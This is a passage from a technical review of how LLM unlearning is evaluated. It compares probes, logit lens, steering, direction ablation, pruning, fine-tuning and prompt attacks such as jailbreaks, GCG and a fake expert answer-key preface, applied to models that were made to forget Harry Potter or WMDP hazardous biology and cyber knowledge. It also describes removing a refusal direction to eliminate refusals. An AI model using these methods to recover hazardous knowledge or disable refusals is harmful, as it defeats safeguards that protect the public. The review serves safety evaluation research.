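| What is Harry's owl called? | Hedwig | Garfield | Errol |
| Who teaches Potions when Harry arrives? | Severus Snape | Professor Charles Xavier | Professor McGonagall |
| What position does Harry play in Quidditch? | Seeker | Goalkeeper | Chaser |

On two-choice questions, the gap between WHP and the original model was much smaller than on the Familiarity test. On short answers, WHP did slightly better than the original. Unlearning can't have taught WHP anything about Harry Potter, so its lead probably comes from chance or differences in how the two models phrase their answers. With 1,239 questions, each model's accuracy has a standard error of up to 1.4 percentage points.

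The hard questions are better evidence than the easy ones of whether a model knows the books. In the easy version, a model can rule out Garfield as Harry's owl just by knowing that he is a cartoon cat. The hard version offers Errol, who is also an owl in the series, so only a model that knows the story can tell which owl is Harry's.

### Probes at every layer

Lynch and colleagues also used the two-choice questions for their probes. They recorded the residual stream at the last token and trained a separate probe for each layer of each model. Some were ordinary linear probes trained on the right answers. The others were unsupervised and trained by contrast-consistent search (CCS), for which they used the labels only to decide which end of the scale meant "true".

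On easy questions, supervised probes were equally accurate on WHP and on the original model, and much more accurate than the original model's own choices between A and B. On hard questions, the probes on WHP were somewhat less accurate than those on the original, a difference Lynch and colleagues call noticeable but relatively small. Both sets of probes were still more accurate than the original model's own answers.

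The CCS probes were less reliable. On easy questions their best results were similar for both models, but on WHP their accuracy dropped sharply at some layers, perhaps because they had picked up some other feature that also satisfied the CCS loss. On hard questions they barely matched the accuracy of the models' own answers, and the results varied from layer to layer even in the original model. Poor CCS results on the hard questions therefore don't show that WHP had little knowledge of the books left, since the same probes did little better on the original model, which certainly had that knowledge.

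Lynch and colleagues conclude that a probe can often decode the right answer when WHP gives a wrong one. This is plausible, but they report no control task, and a probe could answer the easy questions using a shortcut. It could learn to detect which option belongs in a story about wizards, which would be enough to choose Snape over Charles Xavier even if WHP retained none of the plot.

Running the same probes on the original model helps, since any cue in the wording is available in both models, but it doesn't show how much of the original's knowledge WHP has lost. Suppose the hard-question probes scored 80% on the original and 75% on WHP. If probes on a model never trained on the books scored 50%, WHP would have lost 5 of 30 points, or a sixth of the decodable knowledge. If they scored 70% from cues alone, WHP would have lost half. Like the fine-tuning experiment, the probing experiment lacks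 such a model as a control.

### The results side by side

| Test | Score | WHP compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompts | Familiarity | 77% lower |
| Spanish and Russian prompts | Familiarity | Lower |
| Jailbreaks and hints | Familiarity | Lower, by a smaller share |
| Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences | Familiarity | Near the original's starting score, below the fine-tuned original |
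| Short-answer trivia | Accuracy | Slightly higher |
| Two-choice trivia | Accuracy | Slightly lower |
| Supervised probes, easy questions | Probe accuracy | Equal |
| Supervised probes, hard questions | Probe accuracy | Slightly lower |
| CCS probes, easy questions | Probe accuracy | Similar, but unstable across layers |
| CCS probes, hard questions | Probe accuracy | Unclear |

The results change most when trivia replaces Familiarity, which requires no training or access to the model's internals. WHP looks thoroughly unlearned when scored on Familiarity but almost untouched when scored on trivia.

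Lynch and colleagues attribute this to WHP's training. The training targets replaced words specific to the books with generic ones, and responses earn Familiarity points for using the specific words. Figures from Eldan and Russinovich show the effect. After "Harry Potter studies", the original model gave "magic" a probability of 22%. After 120 training steps this was practically zero, and the probability of "the" had risen from 9% to 57%. A model can learn to avoid words specific to the books without losing the facts, and avoiding them doesn't lower its score when the question asks only for the letter A or B.

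Eldan and Russinovich also measured the total probability that the model gives to book-specific next words, averaged over 30 prompts. This score fell from 0.244 to 0.006, closely matching their Familiarity results. But both scores measure the same vocabulary, so their agreement doesn't show that the knowledge was gone.

The explanation fits the two-choice questions better than the short answers. To name Harry's owl, WHP has to write "Hedwig", the sort of word its training discouraged. Lynch and colleagues point out that answering questions is a different task from continuing a story, and the training may have affected question answering less. The training did change some answers. When Eldan and Russinovich asked their model who Harry Potter is, it described him as a British actor, writer and director. It remains unclear why WHP did so well on short answers.

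The training also affected subjects related to Harry Potter. Lynch and colleagues adapted Familiarity to English mythology, Dungeons & Dragons, the making of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*, with 45 to 50 prompts for each. WHP scored lower than the original model on four of the five, with significant losses on mythology and film production. This damage didn't show up in the general benchmarks that Eldan and Russinovich used, where scores had barely changed.

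These results can't show whether probing or fine-tuning is the better test. Lynch and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models by Familiarity and the probes by accuracy on two-choice questions, and these scores can't be converted into each other. They could have given the fine-tuned models the trivia questions, but WHP had lost so little accuracy on them that the recovery fraction would have had a tiny denominator and mostly measured noise. The study also covers only one seven-billion-parameter model and one unlearning method. WHP leaves the activations orderly enough for probes to read, but a method like RMU, which scrambles them, may not.

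### Steering WHP back towards Harry Potter

Lynch and colleagues didn't intervene on WHP's activations. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, did so later. Direction ablation subtracts a component, while their method adds one. They take a question about Harry Potter and replace its telling names and places with ordinary ones in several ways. With $h_\ell(Q)$ for the activation on the real question at layer $\ell$, and $Q_1^*, \dots, Q_N^*$ for the anonymised versions, the steering vector is

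$$s_\ell(Q) = h_\ell(Q) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_\ell(Q_n^*).$$

This difference should represent whatever the model still associates with the Harry Potter names. Seyitoğlu and colleagues doubled the vector and added it just before the last layer, only while WHP produced the first token of its answer.

They tested this on 62 questions that the original model could answer easily, and sampled 2,000 answers to each. An attacker who doesn't know the right answer would pick the most common one, so they scored each answer by how often its most frequent word appeared in the samples. They then computed the AUC, which is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for WHP and 0.92 for WHP with steering. By the recovery fraction, steering restored about 74% of the AUC lost to unlearning, which doesn't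 mean that it restored 74% of the lost facts.

Steering gives cleaner evidence of suppression than fine-tuning on the novels, because the steering vector comes from the unlearned model's own activations on questions without their answers, so it can't teach WHP that Harry's best friend is Ron. The vector might simply make all Harry Potter words more likely, including common ones like "Ron". But even then WHP must still connect Harry Potter with Ron, which is the sort of link Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break. The method failed on models that had unlearned invented authors from TOFU or single facts edited with ROME, and Seyitoğlu and colleagues suspect that it needs a subject with many connections, like a long series of novels.

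*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a less successful attempt with another steering method. It brought back some references to the books, but the steered model named the author as "R.L. Rowling" and wrote about a "planet Hexaria" that isn't in the books. Steering along directions found in the same way restored coherent, knowledgeable answers in the RMU version of Zephyr. The WHP output could still get full marks on Familiarity because it mentions things unique to Harry Potter. A high Familiarity score after an attack may therefore mean that the model has recovered the books' vocabulary but not the facts.

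Later work with automatically optimised prompts also found leftover knowledge. To and Le applied the WHP method themselves, and 8% of their prompts produced references to the books on Llama 2 7B and 53% on the 13B version.

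## Probes, ablation and fine-tuning compared on WMDP

The Harry Potter experiments scored probes and fine-tuned models on different scales, so they couldn't show which test finds more remaining knowledge. With WMDP, every test can use the same multiple-choice questions and be scored by the number of correct answers. RMU also lowers Zephyr-7B's biology score by more than 30 points, so a test has a lot of lost accuracy to recover.

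### The RMU team's own checks

Li and colleagues had concluded from their linear probes that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, on both biology and cybersecurity and in models of different sizes.

They also ran GCG, an automated search for adversarial prompts, on Yi-34B, a larger open model. GCG got the original model to answer one biology and one cybersecurity question within 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. The difference is large, but only two questions were tested. Łucki and colleagues later found that the RMU version of Zephyr writes gibberish even when given the first part of a correct answer. A search for prompts that make such a model start complying is therefore unlikely to succeed, regardless of what knowledge remains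 in its weights.

Fine-tuning gave the opposite result. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text until its loss levelled off, and its WMDP score recovered. They reported this in an appendix and left the problem to future work.

This result is hard to compare with the probe results. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Zephyr's base model, because Zephyr's chat training made it difficult to fine-tune on plain text. They tested only cybersecurity, and the unlearning method was CUT, RMU's forerunner. It is also unclear what they trained on. Their chart's caption names the forget set, but the appendix names the retain set, which came from searches for topics such as databases and web development. The forget set could have taught the model some of the answers, which the retain set is unlikely to have done.

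### Every test on the same models

Łucki and colleagues tested three versions of Zephyr-7B: the published RMU model, and NPO and DPO models they trained themselves. The DPO model serves as a control. It learned to refuse hazardous questions, but its training objective didn't reward losing the answers, so a sensitive test should find most of them. The control is imperfect because DPO training also lowered MMLU by more than eight points and may have accidentally destroyed some biology knowledge.

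The read-only test used the logit lens, with no trained probes, and the reported result is from the best layer. In these runs, a sentence asking for A, B, C or D came before each question.

The fine-tuning attack used LoRA at rank 128. With five examples, three passes at one example per step take only 15 training steps. Ablation used a separate difference in means computed at each layer. Pruning set to zero the weights estimated to matter for hazardous text but not for general questions. These made up 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model.

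The original Zephyr scores 64.4% on WMDP biology. The other scores were as follows, with the recovery fraction in brackets:

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Ablation at every layer | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
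| Pruning | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |

Ablation recovered all of the hidden knowledge in the RMU model, while the lens recovered none. Even the 6% figure overstates the lens's result, because it comes from the best of 32 layers. At the last layer the lens gives the model's own answer, so the best layer will seldom score below the output. A gain of 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, is therefore no sign of hidden knowledge. When Łucki and colleagues put the questions in Zephyr's chat format, the best lens score and the RMU model's ordinary score were both 31.7%. The lens does work on an intact model, since it scored 66.2% on the original Zephyr.

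The lens also worked fairly well on the DPO model, where it recovered nearly as much as ablation and pruning. The paper gives its accuracy there as 56% in the text but 48.2% in the table. An accuracy of 48.2% corresponds to a recovery fraction of 56%, so the text may have reported the recovery fraction as the accuracy. The table's value looks safer because the same test in chat format gave 50.7%.

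The evidence is weaker for NPO. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had seen almost none of the hazardous literature, scored about 40% on the same benchmark, so NPO could have reached 38.6% with the lens and 40.4% after pruning without any hazardous knowledge. In chat format, the lens score also falls to 34.7%, compared with 32.5% for the model's own answers. Only fine-tuning, ablation and adversarial prefixes raised NPO's score clearly above the range that cues might explain, with the prefixes raising it to 46.0%.

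Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in NPO, because the interventions recovered less from it than from RMU or DPO. That may be right, but their NPO model was also trained much more aggressively than their DPO model, with a learning rate ten times as high and three passes over the data instead of two. Some of the difference between the two could come from the amount of training rather than the objective.

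If refusal training left Zephyr's biology knowledge intact, then ablation and pruning each failed to recover almost 40% of the accuracy that the DPO control lost. Recovering 45% of the lost accuracy from the NPO model therefore doesn't mean that NPO removed the knowledge behind the other 55%.

### What the interventions did to general ability

An intervention that damages a model can hide knowledge as well as reveal it, so MMLU scores are useful as a check for damage. The interventions barely changed the RMU model's score, which was 57.1% beforehand, 57.3% after ablation and 56.5% after pruning.

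Ablation lowered NPO's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6% and DPO's from 49.7% to 46.7%. If the same damage also lowered their biology scores, ablation has underestimated the knowledge in both models. Fine-tuning did no such damage, and MMLU scores rose by about one point in all three models. This is another reason to trust the fine-tuning figures more than the ablation figures for NPO and DPO, though not for RMU, where the two agree.

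Łucki and colleagues also discovered by accident that changing the prompt format can test unlearning without access to the model's internals. An early DPO model trained only on chat-formatted questions scored 28.7% in chat format and 46.8% without it. Another, trained only on plain questions, scored 45.9% on plain questions and 61.7% in chat format, close to the original model's 63.5%. Refusal training had mainly affected the format it used, so they applied the chat format to half of the training examples for the final models. Testing either early model only in its training format would have missed a difference of at least 15 points.

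### Fine-tuning on harmless biology

The five hazardous abstracts might contain the answers to a few of the 1,273 questions, though not to all of them. To rule out this source of answers, Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the retain set. For biology, this set consists of papers from across the subject, excluding the forget-set papers and filtered by keyword to remove hazardous topics.

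Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples raised WMDP accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 52.7% for NPO and 57.0% for DPO. This restored 92%, 66% and 80% of the accuracy lost to unlearning, while MMLU fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully. Training on harmless biology reversed NPO's effect on Zephyr, which suggests that NPO had not deeply unlearned the hazardous knowledge.

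Fine-tuning the NPO model on ten harmless examples recovered more than fine-tuning it on five hazardous ones (52.7% against 47.4%). The two runs differ in length, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result would be surprising if the attack worked by teaching hazardous facts. The harmless, retain-set examples were hardly new to the NPO model, because they were multiple-choice questions from the same collection that its retain loss had used during unlearning.

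Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions, so part of the recovery could come from practice in picking a letter. They fine-tuned the RMU model on ordinary running text, so practice with the format can't explain its recovery.

A stricter test gives the same result for RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses Deeb and Roger's attack, which trains on some of the unlearned questions and tests on others. On WMDP, the attack raised RMU's accuracy on the held-out questions from 28.7% to 54.6%. But when a combination of newer unlearning techniques was used, the attack raised accuracy on the biology questions only from 22.8% to 26.4%, which is about chance.

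### Ablation with less to go on

The 64.7% for RMU depends on having the original Zephyr, which an outsider may lack. Łucki and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation with directions that they computed from the unlearned model alone, using two kinds of harmless text for the comparison. The biology scores were:

| Source of the harmless activations | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9% | 45.7% | 56.1% |
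| Unlearned model on WikiText | 52.5% | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Unlearned model on MMLU questions | 54.6% | 42.2% | 56.1% |

Without the original model, ablation recovered about 66% to 72% of the accuracy that RMU had lost, compared with all of it when the original was available, and it lowered MMLU by a few points. Subtracting activations on different text brings in differences of subject and style, so the resulting vector is a poorer estimate of what RMU added. For NPO, the WikiText direction did slightly better than the one from the original model, perhaps because any single vector only roughly approximates NPO's change.

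The first row repeats a test from the main results, but its DPO score is 56.1%, compared with 50.7% there. Łucki and colleagues don't explain the gap. Small differences are therefore not a reliable way to rank the tests, especially on DPO, where most results fall between 48% and 57%. The difference between the lens and the interventions on RMU is far too large for a gap of about five points to matter.

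On RMU, ablation at layers 5, 6 and 7, the only layers that RMU trained, recovered all of the lost accuracy. Ablation at layer 7 alone brought accuracy to 56.7%, a recovery fraction of 78%. NPO and DPO, by contrast, needed ablation at every layer. Łucki and colleagues take this to mean that every layer can detect hazardous input to some extent.

### A smaller gap in cybersecurity

The same tests on WMDP's cybersecurity questions had less to recover. The original Zephyr scores 42.6% there, and the models that had unlearned cybersecurity scored as follows:

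| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 27.7% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 30.0% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 41.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Ablation at every layer | 41.6% | 23.4% | 36.9% |
| Pruning | 41.8% | 33.1% | 33.6% |

The RMU column shows the same pattern as in biology, even though the questions in this second subject are quite different, many of them about computer code. Each intervention recovered between 93% and 95% of the lost accuracy, while the lens recovered 15%, or 2.3 points.

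The other columns are harder to use. NPO lost only 9.9 points and DPO 9.1, so one point of noise changes the recovery fraction by at least ten percentage points. The best lens score for NPO is below the model's ordinary score, which should be nearly impossible because the lens gives the model's own answer at the last layer. The likely cause is the extra sentence in the lens prompts. If so, a small change of wording moved the score by about three points, a third of NPO's total loss.

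The DPO model that learned to refuse biology questions scored 33.5% on cybersecurity, as low as the model that learned to refuse cybersecurity questions, so part of the gap may not reflect cybersecurity training. The biology model may have learned to avoid anything that looks like a hazardous exam question, or the training may have made it worse at such questions in general.

NPO's score of 23.4% after ablation reflects the collapse described earlier, in which MMLU also fell to chance. Using directions from the unlearned model alone did less damage, leaving MMLU at 42% to 44%, but the cybersecurity score reached only 28.1% at best. In chat format, the ablated NPO model scored 34.1%, with MMLU intact at 55.0%. Ablation at every layer seems to be a poor test of this model, and fine-tuning, which brought its score to 40.0%, seems to be a better one.

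### Why the lens and the probes found nothing in RMU

Arditi and Chughtai's account, in which RMU adds a large amount of noise to the residual stream, explains much of the RMU results. Łucki and colleagues tracked the noise token by token in a question about the possible effects of a virulence factor passing from one microbe to another. After layer 7, the tokens before "virulence" had clearly different activations. From the token "vir" onwards, the activations of almost every token pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. The original model showed no such pattern.

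The size of the noise matters because every later layer normalises the residual stream before using it. Zephyr uses root-mean-square normalisation, which, apart from a fixed gain, turns a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers into

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}.$$

Take an invented vector with only two numbers, where 100 is the noise and 1 is the signal, meaning whatever the model has worked out about the question so far. The root mean square is $\sqrt{(100^2 + 1^2)/2} \approx 70.7$, so the next layer receives

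$$(100,\ 1) \rightarrow (1.41,\ 0.014).$$

If ablation removes the noise first, the root mean square is only 0.707, and the next layer receives

$$(0,\ 1) \rightarrow (0,\ 1.41).$$

The signal is now a hundred times stronger, although ablation added nothing to it.

A weak signal alone wouldn't stop a linear probe from working. If the noise is the same for every question, the probe can give the first number zero weight and multiply the second by a hundred. But at layer 7 the signal still encodes the question, not the answer. In the original Zephyr, the lens can't decode the correct letter until layer 19. The layers in between have to turn the encoded question into an answer through non-linear steps that depend on the strength of their inputs.

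Suppose, in the same invented example, that a neuron in layer 12 responds only when its input exceeds 0.5. Without the noise, its input is 1.41 and it adds its part of the answer to the residual stream, but with the noise, its input is only 0.014 and it adds nothing. The noise doesn't change the neuron's weights or the knowledge in them, but it keeps that knowledge out of the activations. If this happens to enough neurons, the later layers never compute the answer, so a probe can't find it at layer 19 or any other layer.

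Ablation acts before those layers and then lets them run. Łucki and colleagues only needed to ablate layers 5 to 7, well before the answer normally appears, because all the layers above had kept their original weights and could still produce it. In another experiment, they altered the text of the questions so that it mostly didn't trigger the noise. The RMU model then scored within 2.2 points of the original Zephyr on the same altered questions, with no edits to its weights or activations.

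When Łucki and colleagues plotted an RMU model's activations along the two directions of greatest variance, a straight line almost separated hazardous text from harmless text. A probe trained to detect hazardous questions would therefore do very well on these activations, even though a probe for the answers recovers almost nothing from them.

The lens's better result on DPO fits this explanation. DPO trains the model to refuse and adds no overwhelming vector, so the middle layers can still compute many of the answers before the model refuses. NPO's result is harder to explain. Its training doesn't aim for noise either, yet the lens recovered little, and Łucki and colleagues offer no comparable mechanism. NPO may have disturbed the computation in many layers, or the answers may be present in a form that the lens can't decode. A trained probe might have found them, but the study didn't include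 one.

### Picking a letter and writing an answer

All of these recoveries concern multiple-choice questions, and they don't guarantee that a model can write useful answers. Hu and colleagues checked both on the RMU version of Zephyr. They fine-tuned it on text that they had chosen so that it didn't directly answer the test questions. They also had a language model grade its written completions:

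| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Grade for written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| RMU after fine-tuning | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| RMU with the corrupted layer set to zero, then fine-tuned | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Ordinary fine-tuning recovered 83% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but only 9% of the lost grade on written answers. Setting the corrupted layer to zero before fine-tuning recovered 45% of the accuracy and 73% of the grade. Both runs used the same recipe and text, so missing knowledge can't explain the ordinary run's poor written answers.

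A small amount of leftover noise would explain why a model can choose the right letter on a multiple-choice question but fail to write a coherent paragraph. The letter takes one token, but a written answer takes many, and the noise can build up as the model reads its own output. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, misspelled "sanitizer" a few words later, and soon produced nonsense. They suspect a feedback loop in which each mildly hazardous word brings on more noise, which spoils the words that follow.

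A tester who fine-tuned the RMU model and then judged only its written answers would have concluded, wrongly, that almost nothing had survived.

### From "no probe finds it" to "the model lacks it"

Li and colleagues correctly found that the answers were missing from the activations, but it was a mistake to conclude that they were also missing from the weights.

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed probe should count. A tester who starts with some odds that unlearning removed the knowledge should multiply them by

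$$L = \frac{P(\text{probe fails} \mid \text{knowledge removed})}{P(\text{probe fails} \mid \text{knowledge suppressed})}.$$

The numerator is close to 1, because a probe will almost always fail when there is nothing to find, so $L$ depends almost entirely on the denominator. Suppose removal and suppression seem equally likely beforehand. If probes would miss suppressed knowledge only 20% of the time, a failure gives $L = 5$ and raises the probability of removal from 50% to 83%. If they would miss it 95% of the time, $L$ is about 1.05 and the probability rises only to 51%. These percentages are invented, but refusal training is closer to the first case, since the lens found over half of what the DPO model had lost, and RMU is closer to the second.

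A tester can often tell which case applies before trusting a failed probe. If the unlearned model's activations suddenly become much larger at some layer, or if the activations for most tokens in a hazardous question point in the same direction, the later layers probably aren't processing the question normally. The tester can then ablate the shared direction and run the probe again on the model's new activations. The probe would have to succeed on the ablated RMU model, at least at the last layer, because that model answers 64.7% of the questions correctly.

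## The same comparison on other unlearning methods

On Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning and ablation restored nearly all the biology accuracy that RMU had suppressed, while the logit lens recovered almost none of it. This gap comes from one model, and it was smaller for the NPO and DPO versions. Later studies cover more unlearning methods and a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but none includes every test.

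### Eight methods under eleven attacks

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of attacks. Some of the team presented an earlier version at a 2024 workshop as *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. Four of these, gradient difference, RMU, ELM and TAR, have come up before. Representation rerouting (RR) is another name for circuit breaking. RMU+LAT adds adversarial perturbations to the activations during RMU training. RepNoise pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise. PB&J looks for projections of the activations that greatly reduce performance on the forget set but have little effect on other text. The team saved eight checkpoints for each method and added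 one published TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

Five of the attacks change only the prompt. Four of these search automatically for adversarial wording, and the fifth adds a manually written preface that presents the text after it as an answer key checked by experts. The six tampering attacks change activations or weights. One adds a trained perturbation to the token embeddings, another adds one at layer 5, and a third prunes 15% of the weights. The other three fine-tune the model, using LoRA on WikiText, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers. Every attack had to be the same for all questions, so it couldn't give the model the answer to each one. Che and colleagues didn't try linear probes, the logit lens or direction ablation.

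For each method they reported the checkpoint that best combined forgetting with general ability. The table gives its accuracy on WMDP biology, and its grade for written conversation on the MT-Bench benchmark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovery fraction (tampering) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 0.78 |
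| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 0.78 |

No prompt attack raised an unlearned model's score above 39%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40% with almost no hazardous knowledge, so a tester with only the prompt results couldn't tell whether an attack had recovered knowledge or the model had used cues in the answer options. Llama 3 is a stronger model than theirs, so it may score somewhat differently without that knowledge. Tampering raised scores to 57% or more for seven of the eight unlearning methods, and the fine-tuning attacks were especially effective.

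Some of those fine-tuning runs used the forget set, which might have taught the models a few answers. But one attack used a single weight update on 64 harmless biology papers and still raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on harmless text can hardly teach a model that much virology. The paper's main claim is that 16 steps of fine-tuning undo current methods, but it also lists runs of up to 50 steps and 400 examples. Some attacks therefore used more fine-tuning than the claim suggests, though the single-step result doesn't depend on them.

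Che and colleagues also gave each model an unlearning score, which subtracts the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

$$S = \frac{(\text{WMDP}_{\text{original}} - \text{WMDP}_{\text{unlearned}}) - (\text{utility}_{\text{original}} - \text{utility}_{\text{unlearned}})}{\text{WMDP}_{\text{original}} - \text{chance}}$$

Utility here is a weighted average of three benchmarks, with MT-Bench counting for half. RR lost 0.44 on WMDP and only 0.01 in utility, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96, where 1 is ideal. ELM scored 0.95, and these are the two best scores. Tampering restored over 90% of the lost accuracy in both models, so a method can do very well on the standard measures while removing almost nothing.

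TAR is the exception, but Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable because the model can barely produce coherent text. That explanation seems incomplete, because the gradient-difference model has an equally bad MT-Bench grade and still went from 25% to 67%. TAR may resist short fine-tuning attacks because it trains against simulated ones.

### What tampering predicts about prompts

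A company that serves a model through an API has to worry about prompt attacks that nobody has found yet, but not about customers pruning the model. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether tampering results are informative about prompt attacks, using their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private attack, hidden from the team members building the defences, on the same models. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65. So the fine-tuned score is usually an upper estimate of what a prompt could bring out, but the five exceptions show that this isn't guaranteed.

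Fine-tuning on biology was less useful for predicting which models would break under prompt attacks. Disturbing the embeddings or activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on WikiText correlated better with the prompt attacks. In a regression predicting the strongest prompt attack on an unseen unlearning method, adding tampering results improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83 with four inputs. They didn't help predict the average prompt attack. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of models, because 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

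The predictions didn't carry over well to different questions. The institute has its own evaluation of hazardous biology, and scores on it have a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP scores. After the researchers accounted for this correlation, the tampering results on WMDP predicted little about results on the institute's evaluation, though pruning and WikiText fine-tuning were partial exceptions.

### Ablation and arithmetic on six Llama models

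An unreviewed course project, posted online in 2026, compared direction ablation with fine-tuning on six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its author calls the tests probes, but each one changes the model and then scores its answers, so none is a linear probe.

The models had unlearned WMDP biology with RMU, NPO, gradient difference and IDK-AP, and with variants of RMU and NPO called ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU. IDK-AP trains a model to reply "I don't know" to forget-set questions and to answer other questions normally. ILU adds a penalty meant to stop later training on other tasks from undoing the unlearning.

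For ablation, the author used Arditi and Chughtai's method. The fine-tuning data was GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. It contains no virology and no lettered options, so it can neither teach the answers nor give practice with the format. The original model scores 73.2% on WMDP biology. The unlearned models scored as follows, with the recovery fraction in brackets:

| Method | Before | After ablation | After arithmetic | MMLU before and after arithmetic |
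|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% (57%) | 69.5% (92%) | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% (61%) | 57.8% (61%) | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% (64%) | 49.3% (48%) | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% (19%) | 40.4% (14%) | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed gain | 44.3% (37%) | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | No confirmed gain | 54.1% (59%) | 24.9% → 54.7% |

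The RMU result is about as clear as this kind of evidence gets, because training on arithmetic can't teach a model virology. The knowledge behind the 69.5% must have been in the unlearned weights, and ablation missed a good part of it. The same method had also fallen short on Zephyr, where Łucki and colleagues recovered everything by using a separate direction at each layer. The 57% here is therefore probably due more to the ablation than to the model.

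On NPO, by contrast, ablation recovered more than fine-tuning. This result is hard to interpret because the NPO model produces incoherent text for any prompt. For each of the four models not based on RMU, the reported ablation result is the best of 16 combinations of layer and averaging method, which slightly favors ablation.

IDK-AP's scores barely changed under either test, but that isn't good evidence that the method removed the facts. It trains a model to decline questions, which doesn't require erasing the facts, and an MMLU score of 47.3% suggests general damage that neither test repaired. Cues in the answer options could also explain the scores of about 40%.

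The author sets aside the gradient-difference result as confounded. That model's MMLU score rose from 24.9%, which is chance, to 54.7% after fine-tuning on arithmetic, so the training had repaired its general ability and the biology score rose with it. This is a fair objection to using the result to judge whether the unlearning was selective. But arithmetic doesn't teach history or virology, and a model can't answer questions about either just because its fluency has been repaired. The 54.1% score on biology is still evidence that knowledge had survived the unlearning but the model was too damaged to use it.

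The project also tested whether these methods hide knowledge behind ordinary refusal, by looking for a refusal direction in each model and checking it on harmful requests that hadn't been used to find it. Only ILU-RMU had a direction that clearly controlled refusal. Removing it cut refusals from 98% to 0% but did not detectably raise the biology score, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out gains above 1.4 points. In the plain RMU model, the direction only partly controlled refusal. IDK-AP had no refusals left to remove, since it complied with harmful requests that the original Llama refused 98% of the time. The gradient-difference model and the two NPO models were too incoherent to judge. The null result is therefore solid for ILU-RMU, but the test was inconclusive for the other five models.

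### Unlearning by adding or magnifying a concept

RMU's target is a random vector. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, asked what happens if the target means something, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. They found each concept's vector $\mathbf{w}$ by training a linear classifier on layer-7 activations to separate two kinds of prompt, for example true and false answers, and scaling its weights to length one. If $h$ is the original model's activation on a forget-set text, their two methods train the model towards these targets:

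$$\text{RAd:}\quad h + c\,\mathbf{w} \qquad\qquad \text{RAb:}\quad h - c\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot h)\,\mathbf{w}$$

RAd stands for representational addition and RAb for representational ablation. With $c = 1$, RAb would remove the component along $\mathbf{w}$ exactly. The values used on Zephyr for the concepts below were between 40 and 120, which reverses the component and makes it many times larger.

Both methods were meant for studying side effects, and they produced some. RAd with the truth vector raised Zephyr's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9% while its biology score collapsed. What makes the models useful here is that Dang and colleagues ran the logit lens, fine-tuning, ablation and pruning on all of them. The original model scores 63.9% on WMDP biology:

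| Test | RAd, random | RAd, truth | RAd, sentiment | RAd, refusal | RAb, truth | RAb, sentiment | RAb, refusal |
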